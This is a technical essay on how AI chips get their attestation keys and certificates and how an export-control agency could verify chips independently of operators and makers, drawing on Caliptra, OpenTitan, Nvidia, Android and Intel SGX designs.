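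To determine who else has the secret, an auditor needs to know where the seed came from, not just that the key was derived from it. In Caliptra 2.0, the maker can use a seed from the chip's own random number generator, or generate one in an outside HSM and write it into the fuses. In the second case, DICE amounts to injecting the key, and a file of seeds could be used to derive every IDevID key in the product line. Encrypting the seed in the fuses gives little protection against the maker, because the decryption key is part of the chip design and shared by a whole class of chips.

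CHIPS Alliance tells makers to consider whether their factory equipment could use that decryption key to expose secrets, and whether it could put the same secret into several chips. The second possibility should worry overseers, because two chips with the same secret have the same IDevID key and can use the same certificate. One could sit in a licensed data centre while the other works in another country, and both would answer attestation challenges correctly without anyone stealing or forging anything after manufacture.

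Caliptra uses LDevID to protect against a stolen device secret. If a thief in the supply chain copies the secret before delivery, the owner can burn fresh field entropy into the chip on arrival, record the new LDevID key and accept only that key from the chip from then on. The thief can't compute the new key without knowing the new entropy. Enrolment is the risky step, because the thief can still use the IDevID key to sign a certificate for a false LDevID key. The owner therefore needs further evidence that the response came from the chip in front of him, such as a direct cable connection.

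This protects an owner from the supply chain. In export control the owner is often the operator, the party under inspection, so an agency that wanted the same protection would have to do the enrolment itself, for instance at a warehouse before shipment. Seeds leaked from the maker would then not be enough to impersonate a licensed chip. The agency would want to use up all the fuse slots, because otherwise the operator could burn in a new value later and the chip's LDevID key would no longer match the agency's records.

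### Keys from variations in the silicon

Even chips from the same wafer differ slightly, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns those differences into a secret. In a common type, the chip reads a block of memory cells just after power-on, before anything is written to them. Tiny imbalances between a cell's transistors make it tend toward 0 or 1. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip, and the chip holds no stored key to find while the power is off.

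The cells are a little noisy, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. So the chip stores some correction data when it first sets up the key. Say five cells read 1 0 0 1 1 and must stand for a key bit of 1. The chip repeats the key bit five times, 1 1 1 1 1, and records where the two rows differ as 0 1 1 0 0. Later, the third cell flips and the chip reads 1 0 1 1 1. It flips the digits marked with a 1 in the correction data, gets 1 1 0 1 1 and takes the majority, which is 1.

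A thief who reads the correction data learns that the cells were either 1 0 0 1 1 or the opposite, 0 1 1 0 0. If each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both patterns are equally likely and the thief learns nothing about the key bit. If each cell comes up 1 in 60 percent of cases, the first pattern is one and a half times as likely as the second, so the thief can guess the key bit better than chance. Heat and age can also flip cells, and if too many flip, a genuine chip produces the wrong key and fails its inspection.

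A physically unclonable function should make it hard to build a second chip with the same pattern, but the pattern is a number, and anyone who reads it can copy it. Richardson mentions these functions as one source for the seed that a chip supplier shares with a device maker, in which case two companies know the secret from the start. An auditor should ask whether the factory could read the raw cells during set-up, and what now prevents anyone from doing so. The auditor could also ask for readings from sample chips, taken at high and low temperatures, to check for bias and noise.

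### From public key to certificate

However the chip got its key, the public half still needs a certificate. To obtain one, the chip emits a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the process in the factory:

1. A test machine switches the chip into its manufacturing state and has the device secret programmed into the fuses.
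2. The chip derives its IDevID key, writes the signing request and attaches an HMAC tag to it.
3. The test machine takes the request and the tag to an HSM that guards the issuing key on an isolated network.
4. The HSM checks the tag and signs the certificate.
5. The test machine switches the chip into its production state. Fuses record the change, so the chip can't go back.

The tag is needed because the signature in the request shows only that the sender has the private key, and anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair and sign a request with it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, raises this problem in an unfinished draft. It objects that SPDM, the protocol that the H100 uses for attestation, has a command for fetching signing requests, but only the new key signs the request, so the recipient can't tell which device produced it.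 CHIPS Alliance makes a similar point about the first version of Caliptra. An attacker between the chip and the certificate authority could submit his own request and receive a real certificate for a key on his laptop, without access to the issuing key.

An HMAC tag on a certification request stops an attacker from forging the request unless he knows the secret used to compute the tag. OpenTitan protects its requests this way, with a secret that only the chip and the provisioning appliance should be able to compute. Its public documents leave out the details. The scheme assumes that the foundry and the test contractor do not collude to defeat this step. Presumably the foundry could learn what is built into the chip, while the contractor controls the line to the appliance. An auditor who asks only about device keys and issuing keys could easily overlook this secret, although anyone who has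 it may be able to enrol chips that don't exist.

OpenTitan adds a final check, in which the chip starts up with the firmware it will ship with, derives its key, and tests the public half against the new certificate. This would catch a swapped request, because the real chip would be left with a certificate for someone else's key. It wouldn't catch an extra request, so the auditor would also have to compare the number of certificates with the number of chips that passed their tests. OpenTitan makes this count easier because the factory records each chip's identifier at the package test. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes the identifier as a 256-bit number that is also used to derive the chip's identity, with half of its bits describing the hardware's origin.

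The Open Compute Project's remedy is to put the signing request in a signed envelope. The party that wants the request first sends the device a 32-byte nonce. The device combines the nonce, the request and a list of the inputs to the new key into one statement, then signs it with an attestation key that already has a certificate. The recipient can then check that a known device confirmed the new key with a recent signature. This helps when someone other than the maker wants to issue a second certificate, but it can't be used for a chip's first one, because a blank chip has no certified key to sign with.

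Data-centre companies have practical reasons to certify device keys themselves. A company with equipment from many makers can then check all of it against one root key of its own. It also needs to trust the maker only on the day of enrolment, so a later theft of the maker's issuing key doesn't undermine the certificates the company has already issued. An export agency could in principle do the same for each chip it licenses, if the product permits it, which varies even among Nvidia's products. Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes extra slots on that network processor where customers can add certificate chains. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that its external roots of trust, which are security chips that sit outside the component they protect, allow only Nvidia's own certificates.

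### Who holds the issuing keys at Nvidia

An issuing key is safest on a device with no network connection, but staff must then carry requests to it by hand. Richardson warns that getting a signature this way can take days, and sometimes weeks or months, if several people must first open a vault. That is too slow to do for every chip on an assembly line, so makers tend to keep the root key offline and use it rarely, to certify lower authorities that can sign at any time.

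Nvidia has published such an arrangement for its switch trays, the units that carry traffic between the GPUs in a rack. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) lists four levels:

| Level | Key | Where it is | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root key | A central Nvidia service for root keys | Certificates for level 2 |
| 2 | Issuing key for tray identities | Nvidia headquarters | Certificates for level 3 |
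| 3 | Issuing keys for production | Provisioning systems at the manufacturing facilities | Each tray's certificate |
| 4 | Device key | A security chip in the tray | The tray's attestations |

The third-level keys are the most exposed, because they have to be available whenever the line is running and whoever holds one can certify any number of trays. Nvidia's certificate download page offers four third-level certificates for the switch trays of its Vera Rubin generation, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. If these follow the published scheme, at least four keys in factories can certify such a tray. The gaps in the numbering may or may not mean that there are more. An auditor would want to know which facility each number corresponds to and whether Nvidia or a contractor runs it.

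She would also have to talk to a second company, the manufacturer of the security chip on the fourth level, which is a trusted platform module (TPM). That manufacturer certifies a separate key that shows the module to be genuine. The tray's device key comes from the same family of keys, which a TPM computes from an internal seed. If the manufacturer supplied the seed from outside the chip and kept a copy, it could recompute the device key. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* states that, in an earlier generation of switch systems, only the attesting components hold their identity keys. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish who could regenerate the keys.

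This table describes switch trays, not Nvidia's GPUs. The chain that the IBM and Ohio State researchers recovered from an H100 has five certificates, including one for the GPU model. Nvidia may guard the GPU's issuing keys in a similar way, but the switch tray document doesn't show whether it does.

### A registry instead of a certificate

A maker can also certify devices without keeping a key to sign their certificates. In OpenTitan's alternative, the chip signs its own certificate. Since this does not prove that the chip is genuine, the verifier looks up the public key in a registry of genuine devices. OpenTitan requires that only authenticated parties can add entries and that chip owners can confirm they are connected to the real registry. The maker can remove one device from the registry without affecting others, and can register a new certificate if a firmware update changes the chip's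 key.

OpenTitan considers trusting the registry no different from trusting the maker's certificates. That's fair for the chip's owner, but a registry has an advantage for an auditor, who can copy the whole list, count it and compare it with production records. An extra registry entry has to be on the list before it can be used, whereas someone who secretly issues an extra certificate can hide it until he needs it. A registry that many parties can consult also helps when chips change hands. Without one, OpenTitan notes, a buyer has to rely on the certificate supplied by the current owner, who is the suspect in a smuggling case.

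Google has made a change of this kind on a very large scale. Android phones have had to support attestation since Android 8, and manufacturers used to write the private keys into the phones at the factory. If a key leaked or a phone model was found to be compromised, the key had to be revoked, and customers could lose the services that depended on it. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced a replacement that was optional in Android 12 and would become mandatory in Android 13.

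Each phone now generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware, and the private key never leaves that hardware. The manufacturer reads out only the public key and uploads it to Google. When the customer first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates further keys for attestation and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with the permanent private key. Google's servers find the permanent public key in their list, check the signature and return certificates, which generally last up to two months. Here the request does show which device sent it, because the device's public key was registered at the factory.

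Bires gives tighter control of the supply chain as one of the two main reasons for the change. Manufacturers no longer have to handle attestation secrets, but they still have to supply an honest list of public keys. An employee who managed to add his own public key to the upload would enroll a phone that doesn't exist. A manufacturer may instead sign its devices' public keys itself, so that it needn't upload every key at once, but it then has to protect an issuing key. Android's design document warns that this means buying and securing HSMs, and that some certificate-issuing services may demand a security audit of the factory.

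To protect privacy, Google split its servers so that the one that recognises the phone doesn't see the new attestation keys, and Google can't trace them back to a particular phone. Compute oversight would have to drop this feature if it borrowed the scheme, because an export official needs to link keys to particular chips.

### The choices side by side

One product can combine several of these methods. For example, a Caliptra chip can generate its own seed and then derive everything else from it.

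| How the chip gets its key | Who could have a copy on the first day | What can go wrong | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment generates it and injects it | The provisioning appliance and whoever controls it | Staff or intruders copy keys in bulk | Appliance software, access logs, deletion procedure, factory visits |
| Chip and device maker derive it from a shared seed | The chip supplier and the device maker | Someone copies the seed list at either company or in transit | The same from both companies, plus delivery records |
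| Chip generates it | Nobody, if the generator is sound | Weak or predictable keys, possibly in one batch only | Every public key in the product line, the generator's design, raw output from chips the auditor picks |
| Chip derives it at each start from a fused seed (DICE) | Nobody if the chip made the seed, otherwise whoever supplied it | A seed file leaks, or two chips get the same seed | The source of the seed, who knows the decryption key, a search for duplicate identities |
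| Chip derives it from variations in its silicon | Anyone who read the raw cells during set-up | Biased cells, or a wrong key after ageing or heat | Set-up records, proof that the read-out path is closed, readings from sample chips |

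## Checking a chip without holding its key

Many people might have had a copy of a chip's private key on its first day, but an export agency doesn't need one to check the chip's signatures. A checker with no secret can test a signature exactly as well as one who has the private key, and other people have more reason to believe her result. Some devices, however, prove their identity with a secret they share with the checker instead of a signature, and the agency would have to ask for that secret to check them.

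### Shared secrets

Suppose the official and the chip share a secret key K. She sends a nonce, and the chip returns HMAC(K, nonce), using the same keyed hash that Caliptra chips use to derive their keys. To check the reply, she calculates HMAC(K, nonce) herself and compares the two. Since she can produce a valid reply without the chip, a colleague who reads the record can't tell whether the reply came from the chip or from her.

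An official who holds the chip's key, K, can forge its replies, because she has everything that the chip uses to make them. A better hash function wouldn't change this. Keeping K from her would stop her from forging replies, but she could no longer check them either. The usual solution is to leave K with a custodian, who checks each reply and tells the official whether it's right. The custodian can then forge replies, and the official has only the custodian's word that a reply is right.

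Two other arrangements partly address the problem. The custodian could give an official a list of a thousand nonces with the correct replies, enough for a thousand checks on her own. But an operator who obtained the list could make a dummy server pass, and the official couldn't use her records to prove anything to others, because she had the replies beforehand. Alternatively, the factory could give the chip a different secret for each agency, so that a corrupt official could forge only the proofs meant for her own agency. But someone would have to put a new secret into every chip for every agency that wants to check, and no agency could use its results to convince another.

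### Signatures

A signature check is a calculation that uses the public key, the message and the signature. In the small example with powers of 2, the official compared 2^4 with 9 × 13^3 and did not use the private key, 7. If her colleague knew the private key, he would do the same calculation and get the same result, whether the answer was genuine or forged, so withholding the key from her does not make the check less reliable.

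With the private key d, the colleague could run one extra test. The ECDSA formula s = (h + r·d)/k can be rearranged as k = (h + r·d)/s, so anyone who has d can compute the one-time number k behind each signature and check whether the chip picks these numbers badly. That might help an engineer diagnose a faulty chip. But anyone can detect a repeated k without d, because it also repeats r, which is a public part of the signature. The test also can't show who signed, since a thief with a copy of d can choose k just as randomly as a working chip does.

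A signature is evidence about a chip only if nobody else could have made it. If the auditor has a copy of the chip's private key, a valid signature shows only that either the chip or the auditor signed. One Super Micro defendant allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor. With only the public keys, such an auditor could still write a false report, but he would have no signed answer to attach to it if the chips had gone to China. With the private keys, he could sign any nonce the agency sent him, for chips he had never seen.

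Holding a chip's private key also leaves an honest auditor worse off. If a licensed chip turns up in the wrong country and she has its signature to prove it, the operator can claim that she made the signature herself or that somebody stole the key from her office, and she can't disprove either claim. If she held only the public key, neither claim would be plausible, because a public key can check signatures but can't make them.

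### What the verifier still takes on trust

These checks show only whether someone with a certain private key signed a certain nonce. To conclude that a genuine, unmodified chip answered, the official also relies on an authentic root key, current revocation data, correct reference values, an honest issuer and trustworthy firmware. If a copy of the device key helped establish any of these, it would be an exception to the argument that the official can check the chip without holding its key.

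An auditor who accepts a false root certificate will accept any device the forger certifies. If she had the private keys of all genuine chips, she could see that the impostor's key wasn't among them, but a list of public keys would show her the same thing, and a maker can safely publish that. The root certificate for an Nvidia GPU comes as a file with Nvidia's verification software, and Nvidia tells users who are missing the file to try reinstalling the software. Whoever supplies the auditor's copy of the software therefore also supplies her root key. She shouldn't get the software from the operator, and she should compare the certificate's hash with one she obtained separately.

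Revocation data matters because a stolen device key still produces valid signatures. The official couldn't tell them from legitimate ones even with her own copy of the key, so someone has to tell her about the theft. The sample query for Nvidia's revocation service in the company's *API Documentation* includes two options that turn off the nonce and the verification of the reply. These options are useful for testing the service, but an auditor who copied the command into her own tools would accept an old "good" reply or one the operator had forged.

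Someone checking a chip depends on Nvidia's description of its own firmware for reference values. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service that distributes these values, they cover the GPU's fixed hardware settings, its firmware, its state after start-up, some settings that change while it runs, and the driver's microcode. They also cover "signed opaque data", which Nvidia describes as proprietary structures. Nvidia's signature on the file shows that Nvidia published the values, but outsiders can't read the firmware to check whether it is trustworthy.

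### An invented chip

Someone dishonest who controls an issuing key can pass an inspection without a chip:

1. He generates a key pair on a laptop.
2. He writes a certificate for the public key, makes up a device identifier, and signs the certificate with the issuing key.
3. He looks up the measurements of approved firmware in the published reference files.
4. When the official's nonce arrives, he puts it into a report with those measurements and signs the report.

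To imitate an Nvidia GPU, he would also need an attestation key and a certificate for it, both of which he can make on the same laptop. The certificate chain then leads to the true root, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match. The revocation query may not expose him either, since the service tracks withdrawn certificates and nobody would have a reason to withdraw this one.

The official has done all this without knowing any real chip's device key. Copies of every device key would help him only as a list of which chips exist, and the public halves of the keys would be enough for that. Unless the agency compares each key with its own list of licensed keys, it depends entirely on the people who guard the issuing keys, including those at the factories.

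### False reports from a real chip

The holder of a firmware-signing key can instead make a genuine chip sign false reports, without seeing its device key. The agency's list of licensed public keys can't be used to detect these reports, because the chip's public key is on it.

He could report that debugging is off when it's on. If future chips metered their own computation in firmware, as some oversight proposals require, he could have them report a tenth of the true amount.

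Someone who holds the firmware-signing key can sign rewritten firmware, but in a DICE chip the rewrite changes the hash that goes into the next key and its certificate, and the new hash won't match the reference values. Nvidia's GPUs have a similar mechanism. The sample result in Intel's documentation has a field for whether the firmware identity in the certificate chain matches, presumably to catch firmware that reports one identity and has another in its certificate. To get past such checks, the holder of the signing key also needs to get the new hash into the reference values, find a flaw in the measuring code, or find a verifier who skips the comparison.

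An outside thief might not manage that, but the maker can, because it signs both the firmware and the reference values. Anyone who can give the maker orders can do it too.

| Key | What its holder can fake | What else he needs | What could expose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Answers from one chip | Nothing | The same chip answering in two places at once |
| Issuing key | Any number of invented chips | A laptop | A separate list of licensed public keys |
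| Firmware-signing key | False reports from real chips | Access to the chips, and usually a way past the reference values | Mismatched measurements, or outside study of the firmware |
| Key for signing reference values | Approval of tampered firmware | A way to get the firmware onto the chip | Comparison with other verifiers' copies of the file |
| Key for signing revocation replies | "Good" for a withdrawn key, or "revoked" for an honest chip | For a false "good", the leaked device key | Another verifier's record of earlier replies |

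The verifier needs to know who has these keys, but she doesn't need any of them herself. For an AI chip today, the maker has most of them.

### Who runs the verifier

The easiest way to check an Nvidia GPU is to send its evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which runs the tests and returns a signed verdict. That may satisfy a customer who distrusts a cloud provider, but it doesn't let an agency check Nvidia itself, because Nvidia could return "pass" for any chip.

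Other suppliers' products may also use Nvidia's service. Intel describes its Trust Authority and Nvidia's service as two independent verifiers. By default, Trust Authority checks the evidence from Intel's processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. It then verifies Nvidia's signature on the verdict and includes the verdict in its own result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Trust Authority returns no result. According to Nvidia, Trustee, a verifier that customers set up themselves on machines they trust, also uses Nvidia's service for GPUs by default.

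An auditor who relies on someone else's verdict should at least keep the chip's signed report, so that another party can repeat the tests. She should also not assume that the verdict's date is when the chip signed the report. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) points out that evidence for an earlier Intel service contained no timestamp, so anyone could submit old evidence and receive a verdict dated when Intel checked it, which could be long after the machine signed it.

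A local verifier runs more of the checks on the auditor's side. Nvidia's open-source version dates from 2023, when it checked the signatures and compared the measurements on the customer's machine but fetched the reference files and revocation status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the same arrangement. Intel now offers a local verifier too, which also needs both kinds of data from Nvidia. With a local verifier, Nvidia can no longer present a bad signature as valid. It could still give a false revocation status or approve bad firmware, but it would have to sign a false statement that the auditor can keep.

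Nvidia can also slow an auditor down. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would limit requests to all three of its attestation services from anyone without an access key, which requires an Nvidia account. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects users' IP addresses and the certificates that identify their GPUs. So it may learn which chips an agency is inspecting, and roughly from where, during the inspection.

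The current software allows more independence than the 2023 design suggests. Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* shows how to read reference files from a folder on the auditor's own disk and how to change the addresses of the online services. However, the guide's complete example sets up a local folder but never passes it to the check, so a verifier built from it may still download the files. An auditor should therefore test that her settings take effect. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference and revocation data on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

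An agency could go further and keep its own mirror, with its own software and its own copy of the root certificate. Mirroring the reference files is fairly easy. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* explains that each file carries Nvidia's signature, so the mirror's operator can't alter one undetected, but could fail to update it. According to the IETF wiki, Nvidia's server doesn't specify how long a copy stays good, so the agency would need its own rule for when to fetch a new one.

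Revocation data is harder to mirror. A stored reply can't contain a nonce that the auditor hasn't chosen yet, so a reply with a fresh nonce has to come from Nvidia at the moment of the check. To do without Nvidia, she has to use older revocation data. If she updates her copy every Sunday and Nvidia revokes the certificate for a leaked key on Monday, she will accept that key for six more days.

Nvidia has to supply its data before it knows which chip the inspector will test. To help one customer's tampered chips pass an inspection, a maker would have to put false data in advance where every user of the mirror could find it.

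| | Maker's service | Local verifier, maker's data online | Own verifier, mirrored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the chip's signature | The maker | The auditor | The auditor |
| Is the maker needed during the check? | Yes, for the verdict | Yes, for revocation status and any reference files not stored locally | No |
| What the maker could fake for a single chip | The whole result | The revocation status or the reference values | The same, but only in advance |
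| What the maker may learn | Which chip, when, and from what address | Much the same | Which data the auditor copied |
| Main drawback | No check on the maker | The maker can refuse or delay service | Revocation data goes out of date |

A mirror lets the agency run the checks independently, but the agency still relies on Nvidia's certificates and Nvidia's assessment of its own firmware as the standard to check against.

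### How Intel let other people check

With Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel has already moved from an attestation check that only it could perform to one that others can perform. SGX is a processor feature that isolates a program in a protected part of memory called an enclave. The processor attests an enclave by signing a statement that Intel calls a quote.

In the original design, the processor signed quotes with a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Anyone with the right public key can verify an EPID signature, but customers could not check quotes themselves. Chen and colleagues explain that Intel's software encrypted each quote with Intel's public key before releasing it, so only Intel's attestation service could decrypt it. Customers had to send every quote to Intel, which then learned who was checking, which program they were checking and who had written it. Sending quotes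 to Intel also slowed applications that needed frequent checks.

In December 2018, Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* reported that large companies consistently wanted to build their own attestation services, and announced a replacement called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel's *Orientation Guide* (2019) gives some of the reasons. Many data centres don't let their machines reach the internet, some companies prefer not to leave trust decisions to an outsider, and operators of decentralised networks don't want a single point of verification.

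With DCAP, processors sign quotes with ordinary ECDSA keys, and Intel publishes certificates for them. When a data centre installs its machines, it downloads from Intel the certificates, the revocation lists, data on which security updates are current, and the identity of the Intel program that signs quotes. It stores these locally and can then check quotes without contacting Intel. Intel told a developer that its old service couldn't check DCAP quotes and that service providers had to build their own.

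Customers seem to have preferred the ECDSA method, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. Intel dropped EPID from newer server processors mainly because data centres had moved to ECDSA. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the EPID service, and nobody could then check quotes from machines that could produce only EPID quotes. Any scheme that depends on one company's server runs the same risk, and an export licence may well last longer than a cloud product.

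This change did not require Intel to share a secret with anyone. Intel stopped encrypting the evidence to itself and published the data that a checker needs, much as one would expect from the separation argument. But Intel still signs all four kinds of data, and they expire. In 2025 Jun Kimura of Datachain asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would renew a signing certificate due to expire on 21 May, because his verification system accepts only data that is still valid. Intel issued a new one. If it had not, a system as strict as his would have started rejecting uncompromised machines.

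### Certificates from someone other than the maker

A data-centre company can further reduce its reliance on the maker by certifying device keys itself. It checks the maker's certificate when a device arrives, issues its own certificate, and from then on accepts only certificate chains that end at its own root key. The Open Compute Project's draft calls the remaining trust in the maker "point-in-time".

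The timing of a theft therefore matters. If an agency enrols a shipment of chips this way in March, its inventory stays sound even if a thief steals the maker's issuing key in June. If the theft happened unnoticed in February, the thief could have slipped invented chips into the March enrolment, and the agency would have certified them itself. The agency should record the date of each enrolment and what else it checked that day. The draft mentions that a company may be able to use signs of authenticity besides the maker's certificate.

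The maker is needed only once to establish the chip's identity, but it still signs the firmware. It may also discover later that a chip's key has leaked, which the agency would want to know. OpenTitan expects owners who issue their own certificates to keep a list matching those certificates to the maker's, so that they can act when the maker revokes one. The Open Compute Project's draft omits revocation and is unfinished in several other places.

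The choice of key can also limit how much the agency has to trust the maker's firmware. If the agency certifies a key that depends on the firmware, as the later keys in a DICE chip do, an update gives the chip a different key that has no certificate. The draft calls this deactivation. An update from the maker, honest or not, then can't take effect unnoticed, but the agency has to enrol the chip again after every legitimate update. Reinstalling the old firmware brings back the old key and makes its certificate work again, so the agency has to revoke that certificate separately if the old firmware turns out to be unsafe.

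In a data centre, the operator usually issues these certificates, and the draft is written mainly with operators in mind. But an operator's certificate can't be used to check the operator, who could issue one for a laptop as easily as for a chip. For export control, the issuer has to be the agency or someone it trusts. The draft permits this, because a device can hold certificates from several issuers at once and each verifier can request the one it wants. This would also suit two governments that don't trust each other.

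### Proofs that don't name the chip

The developer who asked Intel about DCAP said he would lose some privacy by switching to it. A certificate identifies the chip, so anyone who checks it twice knows that it's the same chip. EPID prevents this because it is a group signature scheme, in which one public key matches many private keys. A signature shows that some member of the group signed, but not which one.

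The idea came from Direct Anonymous Attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen developed for trusted platform modules. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it in version 1.2 of its specification, and *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) added better ways to revoke a member's key. Each chip picks a secret number, and the maker certifies the number without seeing it, so the maker has no database of private keys to lose. When the chip signs, it proves that it has a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate, using a more elaborate version of the exchange with powers of 2.

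A signature also includes a base number and the result of raising that base to the power of the chip's secret. Take chip A with the secret 7 and chip B with the secret 5, and calculate modulo 23 again. With the base 3, chip A sends 3^7 = 2 and chip B sends 3^5 = 13. There are two ways to choose the base:

- The chip picks a random base each time. Chip A might send 3 and 2 today, then 4 and 8 tomorrow. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to tell that the same secret produced both pairs.
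- The base comes from the verifier's name. If this verifier's base is always 3, chip A sends her a 2 every time. She can recognise it, but a verifier with a different base can't match her records with his own.

Random bases would make an inventory useless. An operator licensed for 1,000 chips could keep one and sell the other 999. If an official then sent 1,000 challenges, the remaining chip could answer them all with valid signatures, and she couldn't tell that they came from one chip. A thief with a single leaked key could do the same without any chip. Intel recommended fixed bases as the better protection against compromise.

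With a fixed base, the official would receive the same number 1,000 times and catch the operator. So she can count chips without knowing their names. But she also wants to know whether these are the licensed chips, and she can't learn that from a number she has never seen before. She would have to record each chip's number next to its serial number before shipment. The number would then serve as the chip's name, and an ordinary certificate would identify the chip more simply.

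### Judging a claim of independent verification

Nvidia says that attestation provides "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified. If its own service does the checking, the confirmation is independent of the data centre's operator but not of Nvidia. An agency that hears such a claim, from any company, could ask the following:

1. **Does the verifier hold any secret that could produce a valid proof?** If so, its records are only as good as its word.
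2. **Does the verifier test the chip's own signature, or somebody else's verdict?** Ask to see the code that does it.
3. **What happens if the maker's servers are unreachable?** Disconnect them and see. A verifier that stops working was relying on them, whatever the brochure says.
4. **How did the root key get there?** It should have come by a route that neither the operator nor an intruder at the software supplier could have changed alone.
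5. **How old can the revocation data be?** A figure in hours or days is a good answer. "Real time" is good only if the verifier tests the signature and the nonce on each reply.
6. **Who wrote the reference values, and who else has examined the firmware?** For Nvidia's GPUs, outsiders can't examine most of it, so an honest claim of independence should say so.
7. **Who can issue a device certificate, and does anyone compare the certificates with a separate list of real chips?**
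8. **Who can sign the firmware that writes the reports?** If the same company also signs the reference values, ask what would stop it from approving a dishonest version.
9. **Does each result identify a particular chip?**
10. **Can a second party repeat the check next year from the saved records?** She would need the nonce, the signed report, the certificates, the reference files and the revocation reply, along with some evidence of when the verifier chose the nonce.

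## Central key storage: what it gains and what it risks

A checker can test a chip's signature without any secret, so nobody has to collect device keys in order to check chips. Companies still keep collections of keys for other reasons, and "central storage" can mean any of these:

- **A database of public keys.** It contains no secret, and a thief who copies it can't sign anything. Nvidia offers public keys for download, along with root certificates for two of its networking products.
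- **A store of device keys.** Anyone who copies it can impersonate every chip in it.
- **A store of secrets that yield the device keys,** such as a file of the seeds in DICE chips' fuses. A thief needs one more calculation to do the same damage.
- **A vault for issuing keys.** These keys can't sign as an existing chip, but they can certify new ones.

Attestation needs either a central issuing key or a central registry of genuine public keys, so that a verifier can tell a real chip's key from one that a smuggler made on a laptop. A registry contains no secrets, but its operator must stop strangers from adding entries, which in practice means guarding a key. An export agency also needs a list of the public keys it has licensed.

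If the chips sign their answers, storing device keys, or secrets that yield them, is optional. A maker could give each chip the key HMAC(master secret, serial number) and store only the master secret. That secret is 32 bytes, short enough to copy by hand, and can be used to derive the key of every chip in the product line.

### What Intel kept for SGX

Intel has run a store of this kind for SGX, its processor feature for isolating programs. An SGX processor has two 128-bit secrets in its fuses. The root seal key protects data that programs save on the machine. Intel says it removes all traces of this key from its systems after burning it in, but outsiders cannot verify this. The root provisioning key is the basis of the processor's identity, and Intel keeps a copy. An offline facility generates the provisioning keys in an HSM, sends them to the factories and records them in a database. Intel's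 online servers get only values derived from these keys.

Intel uses its copy to check whether a processor is up to date. Intel's architects explained on the company's forum that a machine with flawed microcode (a processor's lowest-level code) might misreport its version. The processor therefore proves its version with a key that older microcode can't produce.

Suppose the microcode has 32 possible security versions. The processor starts with a secret for version 32 and applies a one-way function to get the secret for version 31, then repeats this until it reaches the version it is running. Version 5 microcode gets secret 5, from which it can compute secret 4 but not secret 6. If researchers find a flaw in version 5, Intel releases version 6, and only patched processors can then produce the key for version 6. Intel computes the same key from its own copy of the starting secret, so it can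 recognise patched processors without anyone having to send them back.

In the original SGX scheme, the processor chose its own signing secret, so Intel's database didn't contain the keys that signed attestations. But anyone with a copy of a root provisioning key could presumably have impersonated the processor during enrolment and obtained a valid attestation key.

Intel later had to solve the problem again for servers with several processors, and this time it gave owners a choice. The processors in such a server agree on shared platform keys when the server first starts, so Intel has no copy from the factory. Instead, the server encrypts the keys that underlie its identity with the public key of Intel's registration service and puts them in a file called a platform manifest. Intel describes two ways of registering it:

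| | Direct registration | Indirect registration |
|---|---|---|
| What Intel stores | The encrypted platform keys | Only data about the platform |
| What the owner keeps | Nothing | The manifest |
| How the owner requests a certificate | With a short platform identifier | By sending the manifest again |
| Does the server get a valid certificate? | Yes | Yes |

Intel can certify the server without storing its keys. Storage saves the owner from keeping a file, but the server must still register again after a security update, because the new microcode version brings a new platform key and manifest. The owner can't reverse the choice without generating new platform keys. Each certificate includes a field that shows whether Intel is storing the keys. A field like this would be useful in oversight, though it only records the issuer's own statement.

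Even with indirect registration, Intel's service briefly holds the platform keys, because it uses them to compute the server's public key. In ECDSA the public key is Q = d·G, so a service that derives Q from the platform keys must first compute the private key d. The owner relies on Intel to delete it afterward. On Intel's forum, a customer asked why the server couldn't send just a hash of its platform keys. The Intel employee who replied didn't address that question, but explained that the keys protecting customers' data stay on the server. Intel couldn't have computed Q from a hash, but the server could have computed Q itself and sent only that, so Intel would never have received the platform keys.

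### The case for storing device secrets

The best argument for a central store is that it helps a maker recover from a security flaw. A large data centre has too many chips for technicians to handle each one whenever a patch comes out. With stored secrets, a maker can compute the key each patched chip will have and prepare its certificate before releasing the patch, even for chips that never connect to the internet. Intel issues a new certificate for every processor in its multi-processor servers whenever a patch raises the security version.

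The maker could do most of this with public keys. While a chip is still in the factory, it could compute its key for each of the 32 future firmware versions, export the public halves and lock the secrets for higher versions. At 96 bytes per key, the list would take about 3 kilobytes per chip, or 3 gigabytes for a million chips. When version 6 came out, the maker would certify the sixth key on each list. DICE chips can instead use a key from an earlier stage of start-up to certify the new key that patched firmware gets.

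A store would still have an advantage if the maker needed a thirty-third version or an unplanned signature method, since a stored seed can yield keys for both. It wouldn't help if the flaw exposed the root secret, because the thief could then do the same calculations as the maker.

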